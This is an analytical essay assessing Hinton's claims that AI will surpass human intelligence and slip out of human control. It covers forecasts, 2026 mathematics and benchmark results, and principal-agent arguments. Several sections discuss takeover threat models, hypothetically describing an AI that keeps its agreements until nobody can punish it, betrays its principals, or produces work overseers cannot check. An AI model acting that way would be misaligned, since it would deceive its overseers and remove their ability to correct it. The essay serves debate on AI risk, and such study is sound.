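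This answer works well for undergraduates but doesn't cover two-year-olds. If toddlers learn to talk from so few words because evolution gave them a rich prior for language, then Noam Chomsky, the linguist who argued that much of language is innate, was at least partly right. Hinton told Hellermark that this idea is "now clearly nonsense". But if toddlers have no such prior, their brains seem to learn from words far more efficiently than backpropagation does, which is the opposite of what Hinton suspects.

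Hinton's best reply is probably that children don't learn from words alone. They watch, grab, drop and taste things, and he told Hellermark that models which can see and handle objects need less language too. *Baby Scale* (2026) offers some support for this. It trained language models on transcripts from videos of children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. Grammar is presumably easier to learn from a transcript than what a cup is for. So counting only words overstates how efficiently children learn, though nobody has shown that this accounts for the whole gap between children and models.

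A machine that learns less efficiently than people can still surpass them if it has enough data. A chatbot that needed 15,000 times as many words as a person to learn English has still been trained on far more medical text than any doctor has read. The inefficiency matters most where examples are scarce, such as in a new kind of war or a negotiation with one particular person.

The same goes for energy. A brain running on 30 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, and a machine drawing a megawatt uses that much in a little over five hours. Hinton concedes that brains need far less energy, and even uses this to explain why digital intelligence needed people to build it. But a machine's trainers spend the energy for learning only once, since every copy can use the result, whereas each new person has to start from the beginning. High energy costs might limit how many such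 machines there are or who can afford them, but they don't limit how clever a machine can be. Krakauer would disagree, because he defines intelligence as doing the most with the least.

### From knowing more to reasoning better

Even if Hinton is right that digital networks are much better at acquiring and sharing knowledge, he still has to show that they will be more intelligent. In the Toronto abstract he makes both claims in one sentence. According to Kalvapalle (2024), he said in Stockholm in December 2024 that being so much better at sharing "probably means" that digital intelligence is a better form of intelligence.

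People often distinguish knowledge from intelligence. After Hinton's Toronto lecture, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel told him that she didn't have to be smarter than him to be interesting to talk to; she only had to know something he didn't (University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*). Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech, told the MIT panel in 2023 that machines could already recognise about 100,000 species of plants and animals, more than any naturalist, but that none came close to "a lousy biologist" at planning an experiment and interpreting the results. AI has since become much better at research, but his example still shows that a machine can know far more than a person while reasoning much less well.

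One of Hinton's arguments is that a network with limited room can't store everything separately, so it has to find what different things have in common. He told Hellermark that most people can't say why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, but GPT-4 can. Both are chain reactions, since a hotter heap produces heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. He expects networks to have found hundreds of analogies like this that people have missed, and he thinks creativity comes from seeing them. If so, the small number of connections is an advantage, because it forces the network to generalise.

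This is the most promising link between knowledge and intelligence in Hinton's technical case. Much of insight is spotting that two distant subjects share a structure, and a mind that has read everything has more pairs of subjects to compare. But the compost heap example is weak evidence, because Hinton chose the pair and asked about it, which was arguably the clever part. The AI proof of Erdős's theorem is much better evidence, because the AI itself made the connection between two branches of mathematics.

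He also argues that networks can do better than their teachers. In an experiment long ago, he trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it the wrong answer for half of the examples. Its error rate still fell to 5% or less. Hinton compares the network to a bright student who ignores half of what the supervisor says and ends up smarter than the supervisor.

The network can learn the right answers because the wrong labels are scattered. If they are spread evenly over the other nine digits, a picture of a 3 is labeled "3" half the time and given any other particular label less than 6% of the time. The right answer is by far the most common, so the network learns it. If all the supervisors made the same mistake, the network would learn that instead. The experiment therefore shows that a network can be more accurate than people who make scattered mistakes, but it gives no reason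 to think that a network would understand more than the best people do.

### Learning from its own contradictions

To surpass people, a network needs to learn from something other than people. Hinton's example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It began by imitating expert moves and then improved by playing against itself. This is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and strengthens whatever works. AlphaGo could judge a position quickly, or more accurately by playing out possible continuations. Its programmers trained the quick judgement to match the more accurate one. In a famous match, it played a move that experts took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant.

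Hinton thinks that language models can improve in the same way. Lichtenberg reports that he explained how at the New York conference in May 2026. A model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs. At least one of the beliefs or reasoning steps must be wrong, so there is an error to correct even though nobody has supplied new data. Suppose a model believes that a certain train covers 300 kilometres in three hours and that its average speed is 60 kilometres an hour. Dividing 300 by three gives 100 kilometres an hour, so the two beliefs can't both be true. Hinton concludes that language models "can get hugely smarter without a lot more data".

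If this works, it is a much better reason to expect superintelligence than any argument about hardware. It would improve reasoning directly, with no obvious limit at the human level, because the model would no longer need people to work out the answer first. It would also answer much of the objection about data.

However, a contradiction doesn't show which belief is wrong. The model with the train could correct the speed, but it could just as easily correct the distance and end up consistent and mistaken, as some conspiracy theories are. AlphaGo didn't have this problem because the rules of Go determine who won. Mathematics and programming are nearly as good, since a computer can check a proof step by step and run a program against its tests. Hinton seems aware of this, because his account of an AI making its own conjectures, testing them and learning from the failures was about closed systems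 such as mathematics.

The abilities that would help a machine compete with people are less closed than mathematics or programming. No set of rules can determine whether a plan for a company will succeed, and removing contradictions from everything written about a disease won't reveal a fact that nobody has recorded. A model could still learn by trying plans and seeing what happened, but it would need new data from the world, which may arrive slowly. Self-correction should therefore improve AI most in mathematics and programming, and it is harder to say how much it would help in politics.

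Copying, averaging and the number of connections therefore strongly support the claim that machines will be more knowledgeable than people. Backpropagation supports it too, but nobody yet knows whether it works better than the brain's way of learning. The claim that machines will be more intelligent depends on networks finding structure that people have missed and learning from their own reasoning. Learning from contradictions is Hinton's strongest ground for his first premise, but none of the lecture abstracts from Toronto, Cambridge or Bristol mentions it.

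The hardware still matters a great deal if that premise is true. Nobody could copy Einstein, and students had to spend years learning what he knew. If a digital network ever reasons as well as Einstein did, its owners could run thousands of copies within a day, and the copies could pool much of what they learned from then on.

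## How soon does he expect it, and does the evidence agree?

Neither the novelty claim nor the control claim contains a date. If they are true now, they were also true in 1951, when Turing thought the danger might be a thousand years away. So a warning about the next few years needs separate evidence of how fast AI is improving.

### Hinton's forecasts

Until 2023 Hinton thought any serious threat from AI was at least 30 to 50 years away, according to a 2026 essay by the Chinese blogger 立平坐看云起 (*他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者*). That year he cut his estimate to between five and 20 years. In Stockholm on 6 December 2024 he put the chance of AI becoming smarter than us in that time at 50%, then remembered that he had made this guess a year earlier and changed the range to "between four and 19 years" (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*).

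The change only allows for the year that had passed. Both ranges run from about the end of 2028 to the end of 2043, so nothing that happened in 2024 had moved his forecast. He wasn't attached to the exact numbers. At a press conference the next day he was back to five to 20 years, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). It's unclear what the 50% refers to. Taken literally, it is the chance that smarter AI arrives between those dates, but he also said smarter AI was "quite likely" to have arrived within 20 years, which sounds like more than even odds.

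At the New York conference in May 2026, he said he expected AI to outdo the best mathematicians within a decade. Lichtenberg reports that he thought matching Einstein would probably take more than a few years, but that we would see "things like that" over the next 20.

By autumn he sounded much more urgent. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026) reports that after a closed meeting at the US Capitol on 16 September, he said people had perhaps a year left to set limits. In an interview of 6 October, he gave regulation and safety testing one or two years to catch up if models kept improving quickly and began to help build their successors (虎嗅网, 2026, *AI教父”辛顿最新警告：人类可能只剩一两年准备时间*). A week later the Guardian published his remark that we are creating "alien beings" and "only have a couple of years to adapt" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

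These are deadlines for preparing, not predictions of when superintelligence will arrive. When Hinton talks about the next 12 months, he has a smaller disaster in mind, such as a temporary failure of the power grid or the financial system, according to *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* (Williams, 2026).

Hinton's own forecast has changed much less than his tone. In November 2026, before a meeting with European leaders in Dublin, he said he had been telling people that AI might become smarter than us within ten years. That date, 2036, is almost exactly the middle of the range he gave in 2024. He then heard the AI researcher Paul Christiano say that it might happen within 18 months, which frightened him. Sanganee (2026) reports these remarks in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, under a headline saying that the Nobel laureate warns AI will kill us in about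 three years, but the three-year figure comes from Christiano. Field reports Hinton conceding that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, so he may have brought his own date forward since, but he doesn't seem to have given a new one.

### Christiano's coin flip

Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. He began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

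If both figures assume the same pace of development, the risk must rise steeply. A steady 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). If the first year's risk is 10%, the risk in each of the next two years would have to be about 25% for the total to reach 50%. Christiano says that much of the risk is further in the future.

His reason is the recent behaviour of AI. He told the audience that in the previous three to six months researchers had seen roughly what they would expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. A near-term warning needs this kind of evidence, which the novelty claim can't supply. But a takeover requires more than a very clever AI, so Christiano's figure combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a judgement of what it will try to do and whether anyone could stop it. Someone could share his view of AI progress and still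 think 50% is far too high.

### The Riemann hypothesis and 722 manuscripts

Hinton's forecast about mathematicians soon looked too cautious. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the prime numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is within about 1.1 million of that.

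On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). The next day the organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, expressed "full confidence" in the proof (quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026)).

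Alpöge guided the search. He started from a simpler version of the problem, then moved to one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows what an expert and an AI can do together on a problem that had gone unsolved for 167 years, but not what the AI would have done alone.

The proof also came without a paper, and nobody has yet written a complete explanation of it for human readers, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). A computer can check the proof, so mathematicians can be sure it is correct before they understand why, but people will have no such checker when a superintelligence gives them a plan for the economy.

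OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence of what AI can do with little help. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 of them, all by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt.

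The model made progress on 372 of the research problems, or about 9%. Few mathematicians make progress on that many in a lifetime. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). AI may already have overtaken the best mathematicians at proving theorems, a few months after Hinton gave a timeline of a decade. But people still chose the problems, and much of a great mathematician's talent lies in knowing which questions are worth asking, so these results don't show whether AI has overtaken them at the rest of their work.

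### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI into small, video-game-like worlds without instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

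These scores are a more direct answer to Krakauer than any theorem, because ARC-AGI-3 comes close to his schoolboy standard of working things out without having read the answers. The rise from under 1% to more than 70% in eight months is also very fast, even if some of it came from engineers learning how to prepare models for the test.

But people can solve all of the worlds, so even a perfect score can show only that an AI has caught up with people on puzzles of this kind, not that it is smarter than they are. The worlds are also small, and the AI soon finds out whether a move helped. A diplomat, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether a concession was a mistake, and may never know for certain.

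### AI that does AI research

The early dates depend most on whether AI can do AI research, because AI that improves AI could speed up progress sharply, as Good argued in 1965. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Hinton thinks AI is already close to developing its own next version without human help, Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

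In the October interview, Hinton described giving GPT, OpenAI's model, a 30-year-old idea of his for an algorithm. Within minutes it designed an experiment, ran the code and reported the results, work that would once have taken about a week. But 虎嗅网 points out that Hinton chose the question and decided what the results meant.

How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work AI can take over. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at their old pace, then

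overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose designing and running experiments takes 80% of a researcher's time, and AI does it 100 times as fast. Research as a whole then goes only 4.8 times as fast. Even if the AI took no time at all, research would go only 5 times as fast, because the researcher would still have to do the other 20%.

A fivefold speed-up would still fit five years of progress into one, which would make most forecasts wrong, including Hinton's. But an intelligence explosion would require AI to take over nearly all of the research, including choosing what to try next, and many experiments would still have to wait for models to finish training. Hinton's story is about the part of research that is easiest to hand over to AI. The mathematics manuscripts have the same limitation, since people supplied the questions there too.

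### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, brought its dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors put at 35 to 65% the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That evidence isn't decisive because, as the formula above shows, a large speed-up today is compatible with a low ceiling if the remaining work is hard to automate.

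The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind that month. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

That inference is reasonable for AI research, where programs can often measure whether a change has improved a model. It is weaker for "every field", because law and diplomacy have nothing like a proof checker.

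The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. That is more than a decade later than the AI Futures Project's date, but the two dates are for different things. Erdil gave about a 20% chance to something closer to the group's question, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. The group's range for a similar outcome, a year earlier, is 35 to 65%. The two forecasts do disagree, but even a 20% chance of superintelligence within about two years means the danger is not remote.

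Hinton's 2024 range covers all of these forecasts. It starts at the end of 2028, about when the AI Futures Project thinks AI may already have passed the experts, and ends three years after Erdil's median. That makes it a sensible summary of expert disagreement, but also means that almost nothing since 2024 could have proved it wrong.

### What the sceptics say is missing

Gary Marcus's reply to Hinton after the New York talk was about ability as well as inner states. In Lichtenberg's summary, he argued that a person builds a mental model of the world through lived experience, while a language model memorises the internet. The claim about memorising has aged badly, because nobody had ever posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to memorise.

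Marcus has also made more specific predictions than most sceptics, so his are easier to check. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on a list of things that AI would not be able to do by 2029. The list included turning any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus looks likely to lose on the proofs, because OpenAI's model wrote checkable code for nearly half of its October papers. However, those papers were the model's own, and he asked for other people's proofs. The results in mathematics have no bearing on his prediction about cooking.

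Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models lack a world model, an internal model learned largely by watching the world that lets a machine predict the results of its actions. He set this out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In a podcast interview that year, he said no amount of text would teach a language model that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were soon answering questions about this correctly.

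LeCun also had a mathematical argument, which he presented in a talk at New York University in 2023. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 10,000-token answer would have only about one chance in 22,000 of being right, so a proof 17 million lines long should have been practically impossible.

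LeCun's argument fails because it assumes a model can never go back and repair a mistake. Lean rejects a faulty step at once, so a model working in it can try another. His arithmetic still has some force in work where errors only show up much later, such as running a company for five years. The results in mathematics also don't count against his main claim, that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, because none of them tests it.

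Melanie Mitchell, who works at Krakauer's Santa Fe Institute, has mostly questioned what test scores mean, so higher scores don't prove her wrong. In 2025 she and colleagues gave AI models visual puzzles and asked them to state the rule they had used. When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models got about as many right as people did, but their rules relied more often than people's on superficial features that happened to work. ARC-AGI-3 makes such shortcuts harder, because an AI that has misunderstood a game will usually get stuck. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by 30 points, so Mitchell is right that a score depends on more than the model's ability. The standard score seems to have understated what this model could do.

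Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, made a similar point in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). If a person can tell you that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, you can assume they also know what shape a frisbee is and whether you can eat one. Brooks warned that you can't assume this about a program. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, but his warning still applies to a model that can prove deep theorems. A human mathematician of that quality could presumably also spot an obvious lie or plan a holiday, but we can't assume the AI could.

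In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argues that robots can't learn to use their hands by watching videos, because much of human skill depends on touch, which video doesn't record. This is probably the sceptics' most solid point, but it does little to weaken Hinton's argument, because an AI could gain a lot of influence without hands by writing software, persuading people or paying them to do things. Doubts about AI's judgement in unfamiliar situations are more serious, since politics and strategy consist largely of such situations. The tests of 2026 provide much less evidence about that judgement than about mathematical ability.

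### When it arrives and when it spreads

Another of Brooks's seven sins is to assume that people will adopt a technology as soon as it works. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power used in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share didn't reach half until about 1920. Owners had to rebuild their factories to get much benefit from electricity, and many waited until the old machinery wore out.

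AI could spread slowly for similar reasons, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to take decades in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A hospital can't replace its doctors as soon as a better diagnostician appears, because it has to consider regulators, insurers and patients. This probably explains part of the gap between Erdil's 2040 and the AI Futures Project's 2027. Full automation means machines do the work, which requires robots, new buildings and permission as well as intelligence.

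Hinton's forecast of when AI will be smarter than us does not depend on how fast AI spreads, unlike his forecasts about jobs, including the one about radiologists that critics often cite. A superintelligence could exist in one company's data centre while most offices still used last year's software, and people would already have to work out whether they could control it. Slow adoption would help only if it kept such a system away from things that matter, such as computer networks, money and the company's own research. But AI companies have the strongest reasons to use their best models early, and they start with their own research.

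## Do less intelligent things ever control more intelligent ones?

On *Today*, Hinton challenged people to name a less intelligent thing that controls a more intelligent one. Two Guardian readers responded in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025). Rachel Withers suggested coronaviruses, and George Burt suggested slavery and political oppression. Politicians who direct scientists and owners who employ experts also look like counterexamples.

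Here, controlling something means being able to get it to act as you wish, and to correct or stop it when it doesn't. Influence is weaker than control, so rain can influence what people wear without controlling them. Harm is also different from control, since a mosquito can give you malaria without getting you to do anything.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute sets a higher standard in *Control Inversion* (2025). His "meaningful human control" requires that people can understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. By that standard hardly any employers control their staff, because they can't rewrite their staff's goals. The standard suits machines better, because engineers can already retrain an AI or switch it off, and no employer has ever had such powers over a person.

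### Viruses, fungi and their hosts

Withers's broad point was that non-human things, many of them "seemingly pretty dumb", constantly regulate what people do. She is right about influence. In 2020 the coronavirus kept billions of people at home. But they stayed there to stop it from spreading, so although the virus had enormous influence and did enormous harm, it didn't control anyone.

Some parasites are much better examples. When one kind of *Ophiocordyceps* fungus infects an ant, the ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant and clamps its jaws onto a leaf. It dies there, and the fungus grows out of its head and drops spores on the ground where other ants walk. Rabies makes dogs aggressive and fills their saliva with the virus, so a bite passes it on. Neither a fungus nor a virus has a brain, so both are far less intelligent than their hosts. These parasites meet the first half of the definition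 if acting "as you wish" can mean acting in a way that benefits you, but they don't really meet the second half, because the fungus can't correct an ant that climbs the wrong plant.

A parasite controls its host by interfering with the host's body rather than outwitting it, using means that natural selection refined over a very long time. People have something similar with AI, because they can change a network's weights directly without having to persuade it of anything. But natural selection could keep going after countless failures, and no ant ever worked out what was happening to it. Humans worked out enough about rabies for Louis Pasteur to give a boy the first vaccine in 1885, decades before anyone could see the virus. A clever enough host can escape a parasite's control, so a superintelligence, which would be smarter than any human, might escape ours.

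Parasites also cast doubt on Hinton's evidence. He says that examples of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones are scarce in nature, but so is control of any kind. Lions, for example, eat zebras but don't control them. Nearly all the impressive cases of a more intelligent species controlling a less intelligent one involve humans. If we leave out people and their domestic animals, many of the clearest cases of one species directing another's behaviour involve parasites, and the parasite is usually the simpler creature. The shortage of examples is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

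### Slavery and political oppression

Burt wrote that differences in intelligence between oppressors and the people they oppress do not affect how well oppression works. There is no reason to think that enslaved people as a group were more or less intelligent than their owners, but a great many must have been cleverer than their own owners. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus was born into slavery. Owners controlled the people they enslaved, since they could give orders and punish anyone who disobeyed.

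The owner kept control by force, backed by the law. Even where enslaved people far outnumbered his household, he could call on neighbours, armed patrols, courts and finally an army. Any gap in intelligence between him and the people he enslaved was also small, and a slightly cleverer person can't out-think a whole society organised against him.

Slaveholders acted as if intelligence mattered, though. Several southern American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and they tightened such laws after Nat Turner, who could read, led a revolt in Virginia in 1831. Owners kept control partly by keeping people ignorant and apart. AI companies instead give their AIs a great deal to read, because that is largely what makes an AI useful to them.

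Masters can also lose control completely if they depend on the people they enslave for force. The sultans of Egypt bought boys and trained them as soldiers, known as Mamluks. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan, and they then ruled the country until 1517. They could do this without being cleverer than him because they had the weapons. If people ever rely on AI to run their police and armies, they will have the same weakness, even if the AI is no smarter than they are.

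### Politicians and scientists

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 of his colleagues on the atomic bomb project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he first published surrender terms and Japan refused them. Truman never saw it. The physicists understood the weapon far better than he did, but Truman or the officials under him decided what happened to it.

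It is doubtful that the scientists were the more intelligent party in the relevant sense, so this is a weaker counterexample to the control claim than it looks. The relevant sense is ability at the tasks that bring influence, which include persuasion and bargaining as well as physics. Politicians are usually better at politics than physicists are. The politicians also had practical advantages. The government owned the uranium and the factories, it could replace anyone who resigned, and most of the scientists accepted its right to decide.

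A superintelligence would outperform the politicians at politics too, so it wouldn't have the physicists' main weakness. At first it would still depend on electricity, chips and buildings that belong to other people, which might give those people real control over it for a while. That control would weaken once the superintelligence could pay for these things itself or find others willing to provide them.

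### How employers direct experts

Owners and their expert staff are the most common case. Few hospital directors could do their surgeons' work, and shareholders direct engineers whose drawings they couldn't read. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who usually knows more about it and wants something slightly different.

Suppose a company hires an engineer for a project. Doing the work properly costs her effort that she values at $1,000. The project then succeeds with a probability of 80%, but if she slacks, it still succeeds with a probability of 60%. The company sees only whether it succeeded. It offers a bonus for success and can't fine her for failure. Hard work is worth her while only if

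0.8 × bonus − 1,000 ≥ 0.6 × bonus

so the bonus must be at least $5,000. On average she collects $4,000 for effort worth $1,000. The extra $3,000 is an agency rent, the amount the principal has to give up because it can't see what the agent is doing.

Monitoring makes this cheaper. If an inspector checks the work, so that an engineer who slacks gets the bonus only 20% of the time, a bonus of $1,667 is enough and her rent falls to about $333. In general, if proper work costs the agent *c* and earns the bonus with probability *p*, while slacking earns it with probability *q*, then

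agency rent = *c* × *q* / (*p* − *q*)

The principal's intelligence doesn't appear in this formula. The principal only has to be able to tell good work from bad, by whatever means. A mathematician who can't follow a 17-million-line proof can still have a computer check it. But as *q* gets closer to *p*, the rent grows without limit, and once bad work looks exactly like good work, no bonus will get the agent to work properly. A superintelligence could put us in that position whenever we had no independent way to check its results.

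Competition also helps, because a principal with several similar agents can hire the one who asks for the smallest rent. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, point out that competition might be fiercer among AIs than among people, because copying an AI is easier than training another surgeon. That would keep rents down if the copies really competed. But copies of one model might have the same aims and blind spots, in which case hiring ten of them would be little better than hiring one.

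In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the instructions people give an AI with contracts, which are usually and perhaps necessarily incomplete. If a builder finds an old well under your kitchen, your contract probably doesn't cover it. You rely on custom, the courts and his wish for more work to make him act sensibly. An AI might encounter many situations that its instructions don't cover.

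### Does this literature make AI less frightening?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks they do. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he replied to Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems gradually gain influence until people lose control, for instance when an automated corporation takes the money and runs. Hanson objected that this fear doesn't fit what economists know about agency failures, which are usually limited.

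Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems rich as a group, and people would then share the world with a powerful competitor they might end up fighting. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. Economists' models cover how much an agent can extract from a principal, but they don't count it as a rent if the agent saves up its wages, buys a gun and shoots the principal.

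Stuart Armstrong made a simpler objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He argued that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's reassurance depends on institutions or rivals that can catch and punish an AI. Most principal-agent models assume that a court will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson think this is reasonable for AIs about as smart as people, and add that people would soon stop using AIs that broke their contracts. That would deal with an AI that cheated early and openly, but not with one that kept every agreement until nobody could punish it.

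Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They searched extensively and spoke to several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers. Economists had mostly studied the opposite case, such as a clever company that exploits a confused customer. The literature covers agents who know more than their principals, but has almost nothing on agents who reason better. Many models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist, gave them the example of a principal who rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide. The principal could end up paying for a chemical reaction that does this but indirectly kills everyone, because the principal hadn't thought of that reaction.

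Carlier and Davidson's essay did not persuade Hanson. In the comments on it, he wrote that one can object to the assumptions of any theory, and that those who say AI is radically different from the cases economists know bear the burden of argument. He added that real principals are no doubt often unaware of things their agents could do. If models that leave this out failed to explain many real agency problems, he argued, economists would have plenty of scope to build models that include it.

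He has a point about ordinary delegation, which probably covers most uses of AI today. But the difference he asks for is that employment works because someone stronger than the agent backs the principal, and a superintelligence might be stronger than anyone who could. Carlier and Davidson suggest that rulers killed by their own bodyguards may be a closer parallel than employees who shirk.

Some AI researchers now use the same framework for existing systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it both to people who delegate to AI agents and to AI agents that delegate to one another. The agent knows things the principal doesn't and may have aims of its own. The gap between what the principal intended and what happens is called agency loss. The framework is useful for thinking about incentives and information, but it doesn't provide a means of enforcement,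 such as police.

### Is power something other than intelligence?

These cases suggest that control depends less on who is cleverer than on who has the army, the law or the money. Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, then treat it as the kind of cleverness that solves equations. By the first definition, Stalin might be the most intelligent person who ever lived. But cleverness at solving equations has little to do with power, because "the physicists are not running the world." Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate with you. Donald Trump is powerful not because he can out-think everyone, but because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate.

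The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He denies that intelligence can solve any problem, and like Kelly he points out that ideas need testing against the world. He doubts that an AI would want power, but says that even if it did, it would be no more dangerous than a brain in a vat unless people cooperated with it. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave a humorous example in a 2016 talk, saying that Stephen Hawking was vastly more intelligent than a cat but couldn't make one get into its carrier if it didn't want to.

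Hawking could have asked somebody to help, and a brain in a vat is likewise dangerous if it can get people to cooperate. People readily cooperate with AI, giving it access to their computers and email because it is useful. They can hand over authority in the same way. *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025) quotes Aguirre's warning that as AI becomes more autonomous, it will less and less "bestow power" as a tool does and will absorb it instead. For example, a minister might sign whatever an AI drafts because its drafts have always been better than hers, so that she keeps the authority while the AI makes most of the decisions.

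Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, make the most developed case that power matters more than intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they argue that people got it more from their tools than from their brains. A person with a library and a computer can do far more than someone with the same brain could 30,000 years ago. They consider AI another tool, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than those people.

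Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They think people can keep control of AI even if its aims differ from theirs, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

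The history of chess is a reason to doubt that people using AI will stay ahead of an AI working alone. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but as the programs improved, the human partner had less to add. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most tasks aren't like chess, because in most tasks extra computation soon stops helping. That may be true of predicting elections, where luck and missing information limit every forecaster, but it seems much less likely to be true of engineering or military planning.

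Their prediction about persuasion could also come true without protecting anyone. An AI rarely needs to talk people into acting against their own interests if it can offer them something they want. A company that gives its AI more freedom because this raises profits is acting in its own interest, even if everyone would be better off if no company did this.

A critic in *AI is not normal technology* thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair complaint. A technology that makes decisions could spread as slowly as electricity, which makes none, and still be a new kind of thing to control.

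### How humans came to dominate other species

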